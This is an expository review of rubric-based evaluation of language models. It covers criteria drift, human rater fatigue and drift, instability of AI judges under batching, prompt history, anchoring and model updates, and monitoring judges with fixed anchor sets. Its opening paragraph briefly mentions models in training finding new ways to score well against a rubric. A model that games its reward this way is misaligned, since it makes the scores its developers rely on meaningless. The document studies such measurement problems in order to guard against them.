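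Some systems already rewrite their rubrics during training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes one that keeps replacing criteria that have stopped being useful as training pushes the model toward new ways to score well. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, but a reward of 0.7 early in training no longer means the same as 0.7 later. The developer therefore needs a separate test with fixed criteria to find out whether the model is improving.

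## The case for letting people revise the criteria as they grade

Training an AI judge like a human rater and rewriting its rubric both require trustworthy human scores as a target. Some researchers doubt that people's first scores are trustworthy enough, because people partly work out what they want by grading. Suppose someone is grading chatbot answers for accuracy and clarity, and the fifteenth answer is accurate and clear but condescending. The grader fails it, then remembers passing two equally condescending answers earlier. A loop such as Harada and colleagues' would search for rubric wording that fits all three grades, including the two the grader no longer agrees with.

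Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this phenomenon criteria drift. Unlike rater drift, it involves people wanting to change the rubric itself. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade to find out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs.

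Researchers had already noticed something similar in people who label training data. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, called it concept evolution. A person's idea of a category such as "travel-related web page" changes as they label, which makes the labels inconsistent. They proposed a labelling tool that helps people see and recall their earlier decisions. In a 2016 keynote, Amershi reported that people labelled more consistently with the tool.

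### How EvalGen turns criteria into checks

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool with which developers define criteria and grade outputs in the same session. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that the developer wants to test and suggests pass-or-fail criteria, such as a word limit or a positive tone. The developer edits, deletes or adds criteria.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. A check is either a short piece of code, which suits a word limit, or a prompt for an AI judge, which suits tone.
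3. While the program runs these checks, the developer grades outputs as good or bad. The program alternates between outputs that seem likely to be bad and outputs that seem fine. An output looks more suspicious if it fails a check that most others pass.
4. For each criterion, the program keeps the candidate that best matches the developer's grades, provided that it doesn't fail too many good outputs.

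The match depends on two quantities. Coverage, *C*, is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate, *F*, is the share of good outputs that they fail. EvalGen combines them as

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C+(1-F)}$$

Giving each output a single grade is quick, but it makes the choice of checks less reliable. Some outputs are bad because they are too long and others because they contain a link. A perfect check for links will pass outputs that are only too long, so a faulty check that happens to fail long outputs as well can match the grades better. Several practitioners who tried the tool asked to grade each criterion separately.

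Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input, on two tasks. One was to extract information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients without revealing personal details, and the other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. The researchers graded every output, then gave SPADE all the grades and EvalGen only 16 per task.

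| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Product: EvalGen | Product: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On the product task, EvalGen's checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs and SPADE's caught about 24. Each set also wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good outputs, or 39%. Failing outputs at random at that rate would catch about 19 of the bad ones, so SPADE's checks were only a little better than chance. One SPADE check searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen had an AI judge check that the whole description was positive. On the medical task, both tools missed two thirds of the bad outputs.

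These results are some evidence for letting people choose the criteria, but they don't show that revising criteria helps. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves and had also graded the outputs, so they were unusually well placed to pick criteria that fitted the grades.

### Nine practitioners and two kinds of drift

The evidence for criteria drift comes from a separate study in which nine practitioners who had built products with language models used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. In the task provided, a model had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

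Five participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

Participants could also mean different things by the same criterion. All of them had a criterion against entities with hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which only looked for the hashtag symbol. The first participant couldn't correct this by grading more outputs, because none of the candidate checks tested for what that participant wanted.

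Some of the grades were unreliable too. One participant twice mentioned failing an output they didn't believe was bad, only to be consistent with earlier grades. The researchers asked the nine participants whether the checks matched their grades, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answers were 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to the participants' uncertainty about their criteria.

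This is good evidence that people revise criteria early on, but much weaker evidence that they never stop. Most participants were working on a task they hadn't designed, and only three of the nine either went back for another round or stopped because they were satisfied or tired. Someone who has run a product for a year presumably has a clearer idea of what it should do. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs, and any change to the model or prompt produces different outputs. That is plausible, but testing it would require a much longer study.

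Later work suggests that the starting list matters a lot. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners review AI scores on tasks such as essay grading and résumé screening. These practitioners also discovered their criteria bit by bit. The researchers then built Attune, in which a language model compares pairs of records, generates reasons for preferring one record to the other, and turns those reasons into criteria for the user to inspect. Eight domain experts who tried it added at most two criteria each, deleted at most three, and rarely went back to the list.

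So a better first list may prevent much of the drift, though the experts may also have trusted the list too easily. They had 35 to 40 minutes, and Attune can't suggest a quality that none of the records shows. They also kept adjusting individual scores and the rules for combining criteria, so their standard was still changing even when the list stayed the same.

The amount of revision also depends on how easily people can test a change. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises teachers. Teaching experts compared the chatbot's answers with an AI judge's scores and found disagreements. But they made only minor edits to the criteria because they couldn't immediately see how an edit would change the scores.

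Examination experts also discover criteria from examples, but they do so during the pilot, then rescore the pilot answers and freeze the standard. Criteria drift is therefore a good reason to run a pilot, but it doesn't by itself show that a standard can't be frozen afterwards. A developer may need to reopen the standard more often than examiners do, because replacing a model can change the answers overnight, which a new class of students rarely does. An AI judge can rescore thousands of old outputs cheaply, but it is expensive to have people regrade the examples used to check the judge.

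### Are people learning or lowering the standard?

One objection is that people who change the criteria after seeing a system's outputs may be fitting the standard to that system. The proper-noun case may be an example. Shankar and colleagues themselves write that participants reinterpreted criteria to better fit the model's behaviour. Requiring most entities to be proper nouns may be more sensible than requiring all of them, or the participants may have grown used to the model's mistakes.

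*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes people using Wekinator, software that learns to turn gestures into sounds from a musician's examples. Some students changed their goals to suit what the software could learn, and may have settled for less than they wanted. But a professional cellist learned while training it that their bowing was less precise than they had believed.

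For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used services like theirs. Each participant read three requests, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three AI answers to each request and could refine their criteria or add more. Five language models did the same.

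Seeing the answers helped people notice faults. A dietitian added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended diets the dietitian considered potentially harmful. The language models hadn't flagged the problem, and their later criteria mostly described what was already in the answers. The models dated from 2024, so current ones may do better.

But people also began to ask for features they had just seen. Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding. Afterwards, they each wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Experts, lay people and models all moved towards features in the answers, such as headings, bullet points and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model becomes too closely tailored to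 its training data, and leave open how much of the change was genuine drift.

Their study can't settle this, because every participant saw the answers before the second round. A comparison group that had another 15 minutes to think instead of seeing the answers might also have remembered formatting. They also didn't test whether the later criteria produced better scores.

Individual changes are easier to judge. The dietitian's new criterion counted against the answers that prompted it, so it didn't excuse them. It could still be unfair in a comparison if another system recommended an equally bad diet that the criterion didn't list. A criterion such as "Recommends no diet likely to harm this patient" would treat both systems alike. When a change relaxes the standard, the grader should be able to defend it without mentioning how often the system fails. For example, a grader could justify accepting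 most entities instead of all because readers can easily ignore one stray common noun, but not because the model rarely gets all three right.

### Versions, regrading and fresh examples

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria from the task alone, before seeing any outputs, and later check them for omissions and mistakes. If the developer keeps both versions, anyone can see which criteria the experts added after seeing the outputs and ask why. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI judges, also has users explain how they validated any new criteria.

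Each score also needs a record of which version of the criteria produced it. In this invented example, a developer changes the proper-noun criterion and the model at about the same time. The table shows the share of outputs that pass.

| | Version 1, March: all entities are proper nouns | Version 2, June: most are |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 55% | 82% |
| New model | 61% | 84% |

The new model's June score is 29 points higher than the old model's March score. When both models are graded with the same version of the rubric, the difference is 6 points or 2, depending on the version. To find this out, the developer has to regrade the old model's outputs under version 2 or the new model's under version 1.

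Even a small edit can make regrading necessary. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), three language models labelled the same texts under competing definitions of political events. One definition of a demonstration required at least three participants and another at least 50, and this difference reversed all three models' labels for one text.

People don't always have to regrade everything when a criterion changes. If a criterion is loosened from "all" to "most", every output that passed before still passes, so people only need to recheck the failures. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) generalises this idea by relabelling cases automatically when the new definition determines the label and sending only ambiguous cases to people.

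AI judges don't reliably follow such logic, however. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity* also compared a definition of assassination that counted only successful attacks with one that also counted failed attempts. Any text that fits the narrower definition also fits the broader one, yet between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts that a model included under the narrower definition were missing under the broader one. A judge may also ignore a revision. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of health criteria and left the answers unchanged. The verdict reversed as it should have in only 17% of cases in one set and 32% in another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the rates are low enough that developers should check whether an edit has any effect.

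When people revise the criteria, they also need to update the human grades. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses examples with frozen human labels to find out whether a judge or the system it scores has changed. After a revision, some of those labels may be wrong, and a judge that correctly follows the new criteria will appear to have got worse. Automated rewording can't replace regrading by people, since in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarifying rubrics without human labels made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

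Finally, the developer needs fresh outputs to find out whether the criteria have settled. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. If 5% of outputs have a fault the grader hasn't thought of, the probability that a random 20 include none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A stricter test is to set aside 59 random outputs. If the grader grades them all without wanting to change the criteria, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar outputs would prompt a change. After any change, the next test needs new outputs.

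The result applies only to outputs like those in the sample. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can become less aligned with what people want because user behavior or the policy changes. A developer who replaces the model or opens the product to new users should therefore have people grade another fresh sample, even if the criteria seemed settled before.

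## Do AI judges tire or drift?

Scores can also change when nobody intends to change the criteria, because the scorer has changed. People who favour AI judges often say that these judges avoid the problem, and they are right about fatigue. Human raters get tired and their standards slip, but scoring essays doesn't alter a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and each new call starts from the same state unless the developer has left earlier work in the prompt. An AI judge's scores can still change for other reasons, and some of those changes are much larger than those examination programmes usually see in trained raters.

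### How much human raters tire and drift

Fatigue affects human scoring. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) compared 72 raters on four shift patterns that differed in hours per day and in how long raters worked without a break. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test, including 5,446 validity responses. Raters on shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions. Accuracy was high overall, though, so the effect of long shifts was limited.

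Palermo's *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* covers ordinary working conditions. On validity responses, raters' scores differed from the expert score by an average of 0.163 points on their first day. This gap barely changed over the following weeks, although individual raters had better and worse days. It was 0.012 points larger for evening raters than for day raters, or about one extra one-point error in every 80 answers. Tiredness may be the reason, but the evening shift was shorter (3.75 hours, compared with 6.5), and raters chose their shifts, so the two groups could have differed in other ways.

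Supervisors were rereading weak raters' work throughout, so the steady average shows what raters do under supervision. The average gap also doesn't distinguish leniency from harshness, so it could have stayed the same even if the raters had gone from slightly lenient to slightly harsh.

Studies that follow individual raters do find drift. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods of scoring for California's Golden State Examination and found that it moved towards the average. This makes raters more alike, but it doesn't help a student whose essay went to a severe rater in the first period. Hoskens and Wilson also gave the raters' team leaders feedback on drift during scoring. The planned comparison with a control condition failed, apparently because of contamination among the team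 leaders, so the study can't show whether feedback prevents drift.

*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) applied a many-facet Rasch model to scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take for college credit. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on. Others changed how they used the scale. For example, a rater might gradually stop giving the top score.

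These changes can have little effect on students' overall results. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by three of the scoring company's own staff on a multi-state programme from 2016 to 2018. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable, and scoring of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay scoring became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The researchers estimated that the combined drift changed students' results by less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Drift on one item can cancel drift on another in a total, so the effect on a single essay score could be proportionally larger.

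### Rescoring old answers to detect drift

In trend scoring, this year's raters rescore some of last year's answers, so nobody can mistake a change in the students for drift. However, the choice of answers to rescore can make scoring seem to have changed when it hasn't. Suppose last year's raters gave 80% of answers a 1 and 20% a 2, and two raters who scored the same answer agreed 84% of the time. For every 100 answers, the second rater raised 8 of the 80 scores of 1 and confirmed only 12 of the 20 scores of 2 (60%), because the first rater had been generous to some borderline answers.

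Now suppose the programme picks 50 answers that first received a 1 and 50 that first received a 2, to check both levels equally well. If this year's raters score exactly as last year's did, they will give a score of 2 to five answers in the first group and 30 in the second. The average falls from 1.50 to 1.35, so the raters look harsher even though their scoring hasn't changed.

*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that both exact agreement and the usual *t*-test can mislead in this way. Reweighting the rescored answers can correct the expected values, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable. Donoghue and Sgammato compare this year's rescores with the second scores that last year's raters gave, separately for each original score. In the example, last year's second raters confirmed 60% of the 2s. If this year's raters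 also confirm 60%, there is no sign of drift at that level, but if they confirm only 45%, they have probably become harsher. The programme then combines the comparisons for all the score levels. In simulations, this approach detected drift well and raised false alarms slightly less often than its nominal rate.

Both reports note that the same difficulty arises when one scoring engine replaces another. It also arises when a developer selects essays by an AI judge's old scores and then compares those scores with a new judge's.

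### Chance variation and changes of wording

An AI judge may give an essay 640 points today and 600 tomorrow by chance. In Sunkavalli's audit, lowering the temperature to 0 removed all of this variation for one judge but only part of it for others. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports five runs at temperature 0 for 12 models with three prompts each, and the lowest agreement for any combination of model and prompt was 95.5%.

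Rounding is one source of the remaining variation. Computers often process several requests together, and the grouping can slightly change the results of the arithmetic, which is enough to change a verdict when two scores are almost equally probable. These changes don't consistently raise or lower scores, so an individual essay's score can vary while the judge's average severity stays almost the same.

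Rewording a rubric can change the standard that judges apply. Sunkavalli reworded the scoring instructions in each language without intending to change their meaning, then compared the judges' order of harshness before and after using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated. It was .89 for the Portuguese instructions and .56 for the English ones. The 11 judges form 55 pairs, so about 3 pairs swapped places in Portuguese and about 12 in English.

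A change in the rubric's structure can have a larger effect. When Sunkavalli's judges gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. A developer who tidies up a prompt halfway through a project may therefore shift the scores in a way that looks like a change in the students' work.

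### Earlier answers, scores and opinions in the prompt

Developers often put many answers in one prompt to save money. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a correct answer to a school science question that the model Qwen3 4B marked "correct" when grading it alone. In three random batches of 25 answers, the model marked the same answer "partial" twice and "correct" once.

Xie and Alanwar had five small open-weight models judge 2,000 items for each of three tasks, regrouping the items into new random batches each time. For harmful comments and short school answers, a new batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions, while renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. New batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions by four larger models. For star ratings of reviews, a much easier task, the small models changed only 3% to 4% of their decisions. The largest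 model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the effect may well be weaker in leading commercial models.

An ordinary accuracy check would probably miss this. Batching hardly changed the probability that a judge scored a randomly chosen harmful comment above a harmless one, or a correct school answer above a faulty one. Xie and Alanwar explain the difference with a simple model, in which a judge passes an answer if its underlying score is above a threshold. If the surrounding material accounts for a small share *D* of the variance in those scores, and half of all answers pass, the share of decisions that change is roughly

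$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

About 4.5% of decisions change when *D* is 1%, and about 14% change when *D* is 10%. Changing the batch can therefore reverse many decisions near the threshold while the overall ranking stays much the same.

Averaging over batches doesn't fully solve the problem. The majority verdict from 15 random batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. One model, Gemma 4, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it read them one at a time and 31% when it read them in batches.

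To find out where the influence came from, the researchers stopped a model just before it scored a chosen item and replaced either its earlier verdicts or the earlier texts with those from another batch. Replacing the verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts changed 9% to 26%, so both influence the model's scoring.

Human scores also depend on the order in which items are rated. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people each rated five items, together covering all 120 possible orders. The two worst items scored lower when they came later, and the best item scored somewhat higher. The researchers suggest that people are cautious at first because something more extreme may follow. Raters who have studied anchor responses should be less affected, because they already know the range.

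An AI judge's work is most like a human rater's day when it grades one answer after another in a single conversation. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reports by software engineering students at temperature 0, either in separate sessions or with all the earlier reports and grades still in the prompt. Keeping the history changed the grades significantly and also changed the ranking of the students. The rankings with and without history correlated at 0.37 or 0.51, depending on the order of the reports, while repeated runs without history on the full set of 180 reports correlated at 0.67 or more.

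Zhou and colleagues call this systematic drift away from human standards, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They don't show that grades became steadily harsher or more lenient as the conversation grew. Their comparison with human graders also appears to rest on only about 12 reports, all given low grades by teaching assistants. The model placed five of these in its bottom fifth when it graded without the conversation history, and three or four when the history was included.

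Earlier scores can influence a judge even when they are meaningless. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested eight models by telling them that a text was a revision and that an earlier attempt had received a certain score, which was in fact a random number below the acceptance mark of 4 out of 5. Seven models lowered their average ratings of the same 20 texts, by between 0.03 and 0.71 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. In more detailed tests, the exact number made little further difference, so the mention of a failed earlier attempt may have caused most of the effect. A warning to disregard this information didn't reduce the total effect on ratings, but it was tried with only one model on one task.

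The direction of such effects isn't always predictable. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers to factual questions with and without the opinions of six invented people in the prompt. On one set of questions, Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when all six opinions were correct and lower when all six were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini, did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed. No single correction would therefore work for all six judges. The results don't show which judges moved toward the opinions, because the analysis doesn't track whether each answer agreed with them.

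Developers can avoid most of these effects by scoring each answer in a new call that leaves out earlier answers, scores and comments. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items. Separate calls cost more than batching, but developers can avoid much of the extra cost if the system stores the processed instructions and reuses them for every call.

### Replacing the model

Developers have less control over a model that runs on a provider's computers. The provider can withdraw a version or replace the model while keeping its name. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, which are scored on a 1,000-point scale. The last column shows the change in QWK with the human scores.

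| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score | 90% interval for change in QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | +.025 to +.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | −.128 to −.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 | −.021 to −.001 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +.122 to +.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −.013 to +.030 |

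All five changes in severity were larger than chance could explain. A school that scored one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6 would see its scores drop by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if its students wrote just as well.

QWK clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli had wrongly predicted that it would stay the same while severity changed, so that developers who watched only agreement would notice nothing. A developer who sees QWK fall still can't tell from that whether the new judge is too harsh, too lenient or inconsistent.

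Human scoring programmes have some protection from this sort of change because they use many raters. When a programme has 1,329 of them, as Palermo's did, one rater's bad week affects few students, and changes in different raters partly cancel out. If a single AI judge scores everything, replacing it affects every student at once.

Newer judges aren't consistently harsher, as the mix of positive and negative signs in the table suggests. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having fixed copies of open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals, which rules out hidden changes by a provider. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. GPT-5.5, which they tested separately through its provider, was 0.73 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4 on the main set of proposals.

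Average severity can also hide more serious changes. Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 overall, a difference that could be chance. But it was 0.80 harsher on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. This may be an improvement, because Gemma 3 had given flawed proposals too much credit, but adding the same amount to every score would not undo the change.

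Mistral Small 3.2 did worse, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. Of the proposals its predecessor had ranked in the top 30%, 59% dropped out of that group. Its written reasons still discussed each proposal's features, so a developer who read a few of them might not have noticed the problem. The model could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code, and a reworded prompt partly restored the spread of its scores on proposals. A developer therefore has to test a new judge on the task and prompt it will be used with.

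A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of judgments. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one produced a robust gain in accuracy.

### Monitoring an AI judge with fixed anchors

An AI judge needs no breaks, and there is no point in retraining it daily because it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Any scored examples in its prompt should stay the same from day to day, since changing them could move the scores. ETS raters take a calibration test at the start of every shift, and a similar check is useful for an AI judge. The developer can have the judge rescore a fixed set of anchor essays on a schedule and after every known change.

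Sunkavalli tested how many anchor essays it takes to detect a change in the judge's version. Both versions scored the same essays, with three calls per essay, and a paired *t*-test checked whether the average difference was zero. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. The test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended.

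A standard approximation shows why small changes are so much harder to find. If *s* is the standard deviation of the essay-by-essay differences between two versions and *Δ* is the average change, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about

$$m\approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

essays to detect the change 80% of the time. In Sunkavalli's data *s* ranged from 47 to 104 points. If it is 75, a change of 50 points needs about 18 essays and a change of 25 points about 71. A developer should decide first what size of change would matter, for example one that would move many students across a pass mark.

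These tests compare one version of the judge with another, so they don't require human scores. The developer does need human scores to correct the change. In Sunkavalli's simulation, adjusting each version against 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point drop almost exactly on average, and the error was within 13 points in 95% of trials.

Developers should score the anchors at least twice with the current version of the judge and store the results, since the provider may withdraw that version before they can compare it with the next one. The second set of scores also solves the problem that arises in trend scoring. If developers chose the anchors by their first scores, they can make a fair comparison by using the old judge's second scores against the new judge's scores.

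The anchors should include poor, middling and excellent work. Zhang and Yang propose asking three questions about them, in this order. Answering the questions takes about 200 calls.

| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell answers apart? | More than half get the same score, or scores for good and flawed work nearly coincide | Don't use it |
| Does it rank them in the same order? | The old and new rankings differ more than two runs of the same version do | Rescore past work or keep the old judge |
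| Has only the general level moved? | More than 10% of the pass-or-fail decisions change | Adjust the scores |

The order makes sense, because adjusting the average is pointless if nearly every answer gets the same score. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention and fixed them only after seeing some of the data, so developers should adapt them to their own decisions. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the procedure's recommended adjustment reduced disagreement between the two versions' decisions on the larger set of proposals from 33% to 19%, which is still a lot.

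A product that runs all the time needs continuous checks, but each time a developer repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, a *z*-test repeated after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of the series in which nothing had changed.

The paper's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each anchor:

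$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1+\lambda_i(g_0-g_i)\right]$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the gap between the judge's score and the human score for an anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *g*₀ is the average gap before monitoring began. The size of the bet, *λ*ᵢ, depends only on earlier results. The stake tends to grow if the judge has become harsher, and a second series with the sign reversed tests for leniency. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the developer checks it. If the bet stays at 1 and the rescaled gap has fallen by 0.05, the stake would pass 100 after about 95 anchors, ignoring chance variation.

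This method detected a change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trials and never attributed the change to the product that the judge was scoring. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also lowered the product's own scores, but the method attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 trials.

### How stable is a judge that nobody changes?

None of these experiments follows one unchanged judge for long. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges within five weeks in March and April 2026, and say they haven't yet retested them to measure stability over a longer period. Sunkavalli had each judge rescore 12 fixed essays up to three times during data collection. This was enough to notice when one model became unavailable, but too little to detect a slow change of a few points.

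A year-long study could settle most of the question. Researchers would score the same several hundred essays every week, each in a new call with the same prompt. They would use one copy of an open-weight model on computers with fixed hardware and software, and the same model through a provider. If the fixed copy's average scores varied no more from week to week than between runs on a single day, long use alone would not be changing the scores. If only the provider's scores changed, the cause would probably be how the provider runs the model. Mixing the same essays into human raters' work without telling them would allow a direct comparison with human drift.

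The researchers would also need experts to score new essays every term. A judge could give the old essays the same scores all year and still become less accurate on new ones if students learned which phrases earn high marks.

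## Do longer and more finely divided rubrics give better scores?

Even a small change to a rubric can make an AI judge harsher or more lenient, so developers need a good reason to make one. They often want to "tighten" the rubric, which may mean adding detail, dividing a criterion into parts, or having the judge score each criterion in its own call. For the criterion "uses evidence well", a developer could add a paragraph describing good use of evidence and still ask for one score. Or the developer could ask for separate scores for relevance and explanation without adding any description, and the judge could give both scores in one reply or in two. Many studies change several of these things at once, so it is often hard to tell which change made the difference.

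### The case for dividing a criterion

Separate scores help locate faults in both the essay and the rubric. If a judge and an expert agree about relevance on 90% of essays but about explanation on only 60%, the developer knows to look at the wording of the explanation criterion.

Dividing a rubric may also make the judge's task easier. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa* that only a strong judge can reliably combine many qualities into one number, while a single narrow criterion is easier to judge. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that AI judges distinguished good responses from bad ones better with criteria people had written for each question than with coarser criteria.

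However, criteria written for one question also give the judge information about what a good answer contains. A criterion that mentions a dangerous drug interaction helps a judge that lacked this information, and would probably help just as much inside a longer undivided rubric. Shen and colleagues' recursive splitting drew on sample answers, so any improvement from it may also be due to added information rather than to the splitting.

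### Halo and interference in a single call

A divided rubric is much less useful if the judge scores every part from one general impression. To avoid this, Rao and Callison-Burch score each criterion in a separate call, citing research on this halo effect in human raters that goes back to 1920.

Sunkavalli used the residuals of the Rasch model to test whether scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces halo. If a judge's residuals for grammar and argument tend to be high or low together, a general impression has probably affected both. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 Brazilian essays on five criteria. The median correlation between residuals was .16 with separate calls, compared with .31 when one call covered all five criteria, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli added this test after the preregistered work and doesn't report whether the new scores were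 closer to the human ones, so the lower correlation doesn't show that separate calls made the scores more accurate.

Human raters also show halo, sometimes more than AI judges do. On one set of English essays, the AI judges' median halo was .19, while the two trained human raters had .36 and .47. On another set, the AI median was .37, and the human raters had .53 and .59. But the human figures fell to between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model without the AI judges, so halo figures from different studies are hardly comparable.

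A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and measures it in four open-weight models. On medical conversations from HealthBench, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them together or separately. The changed verdicts were spread across many conversations, and only 36% of conversations had none. Random variation can't explain this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated a call. On scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

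Criteria scored together can interfere with each other in ways other than the halo effect. In one example, scoring three criteria together raised an answer's comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered its factuality score from 3 to 2, whereas a halo effect would have kept the two scores close together.

The study has no human scores, so it can't show which verdicts were right, but it does compare them with GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench. Two models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged each criterion in a separate call than when they judged the criteria together (83.0% against 81.5% for Qwen3-32B). The other two agreed less often (72.9% against 77.3% for Qwen3-8B). The paper acknowledges that related criteria may sometimes give a judge useful context.

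Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, did have human scores. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored essays on three ASAP questions, using five general criteria for one question and the same four for each of the other two. Huynh and colleagues used Kendall's *τ* to measure how well the resulting 13 sets of scores from each model agreed with human scores. Llama agreed significantly better with people on 11 of the 13 sets when it scored the criteria in separate calls, and on none when it scored them together. For GPT-4o, separate calls gave significantly better agreement on six sets and worse on four.

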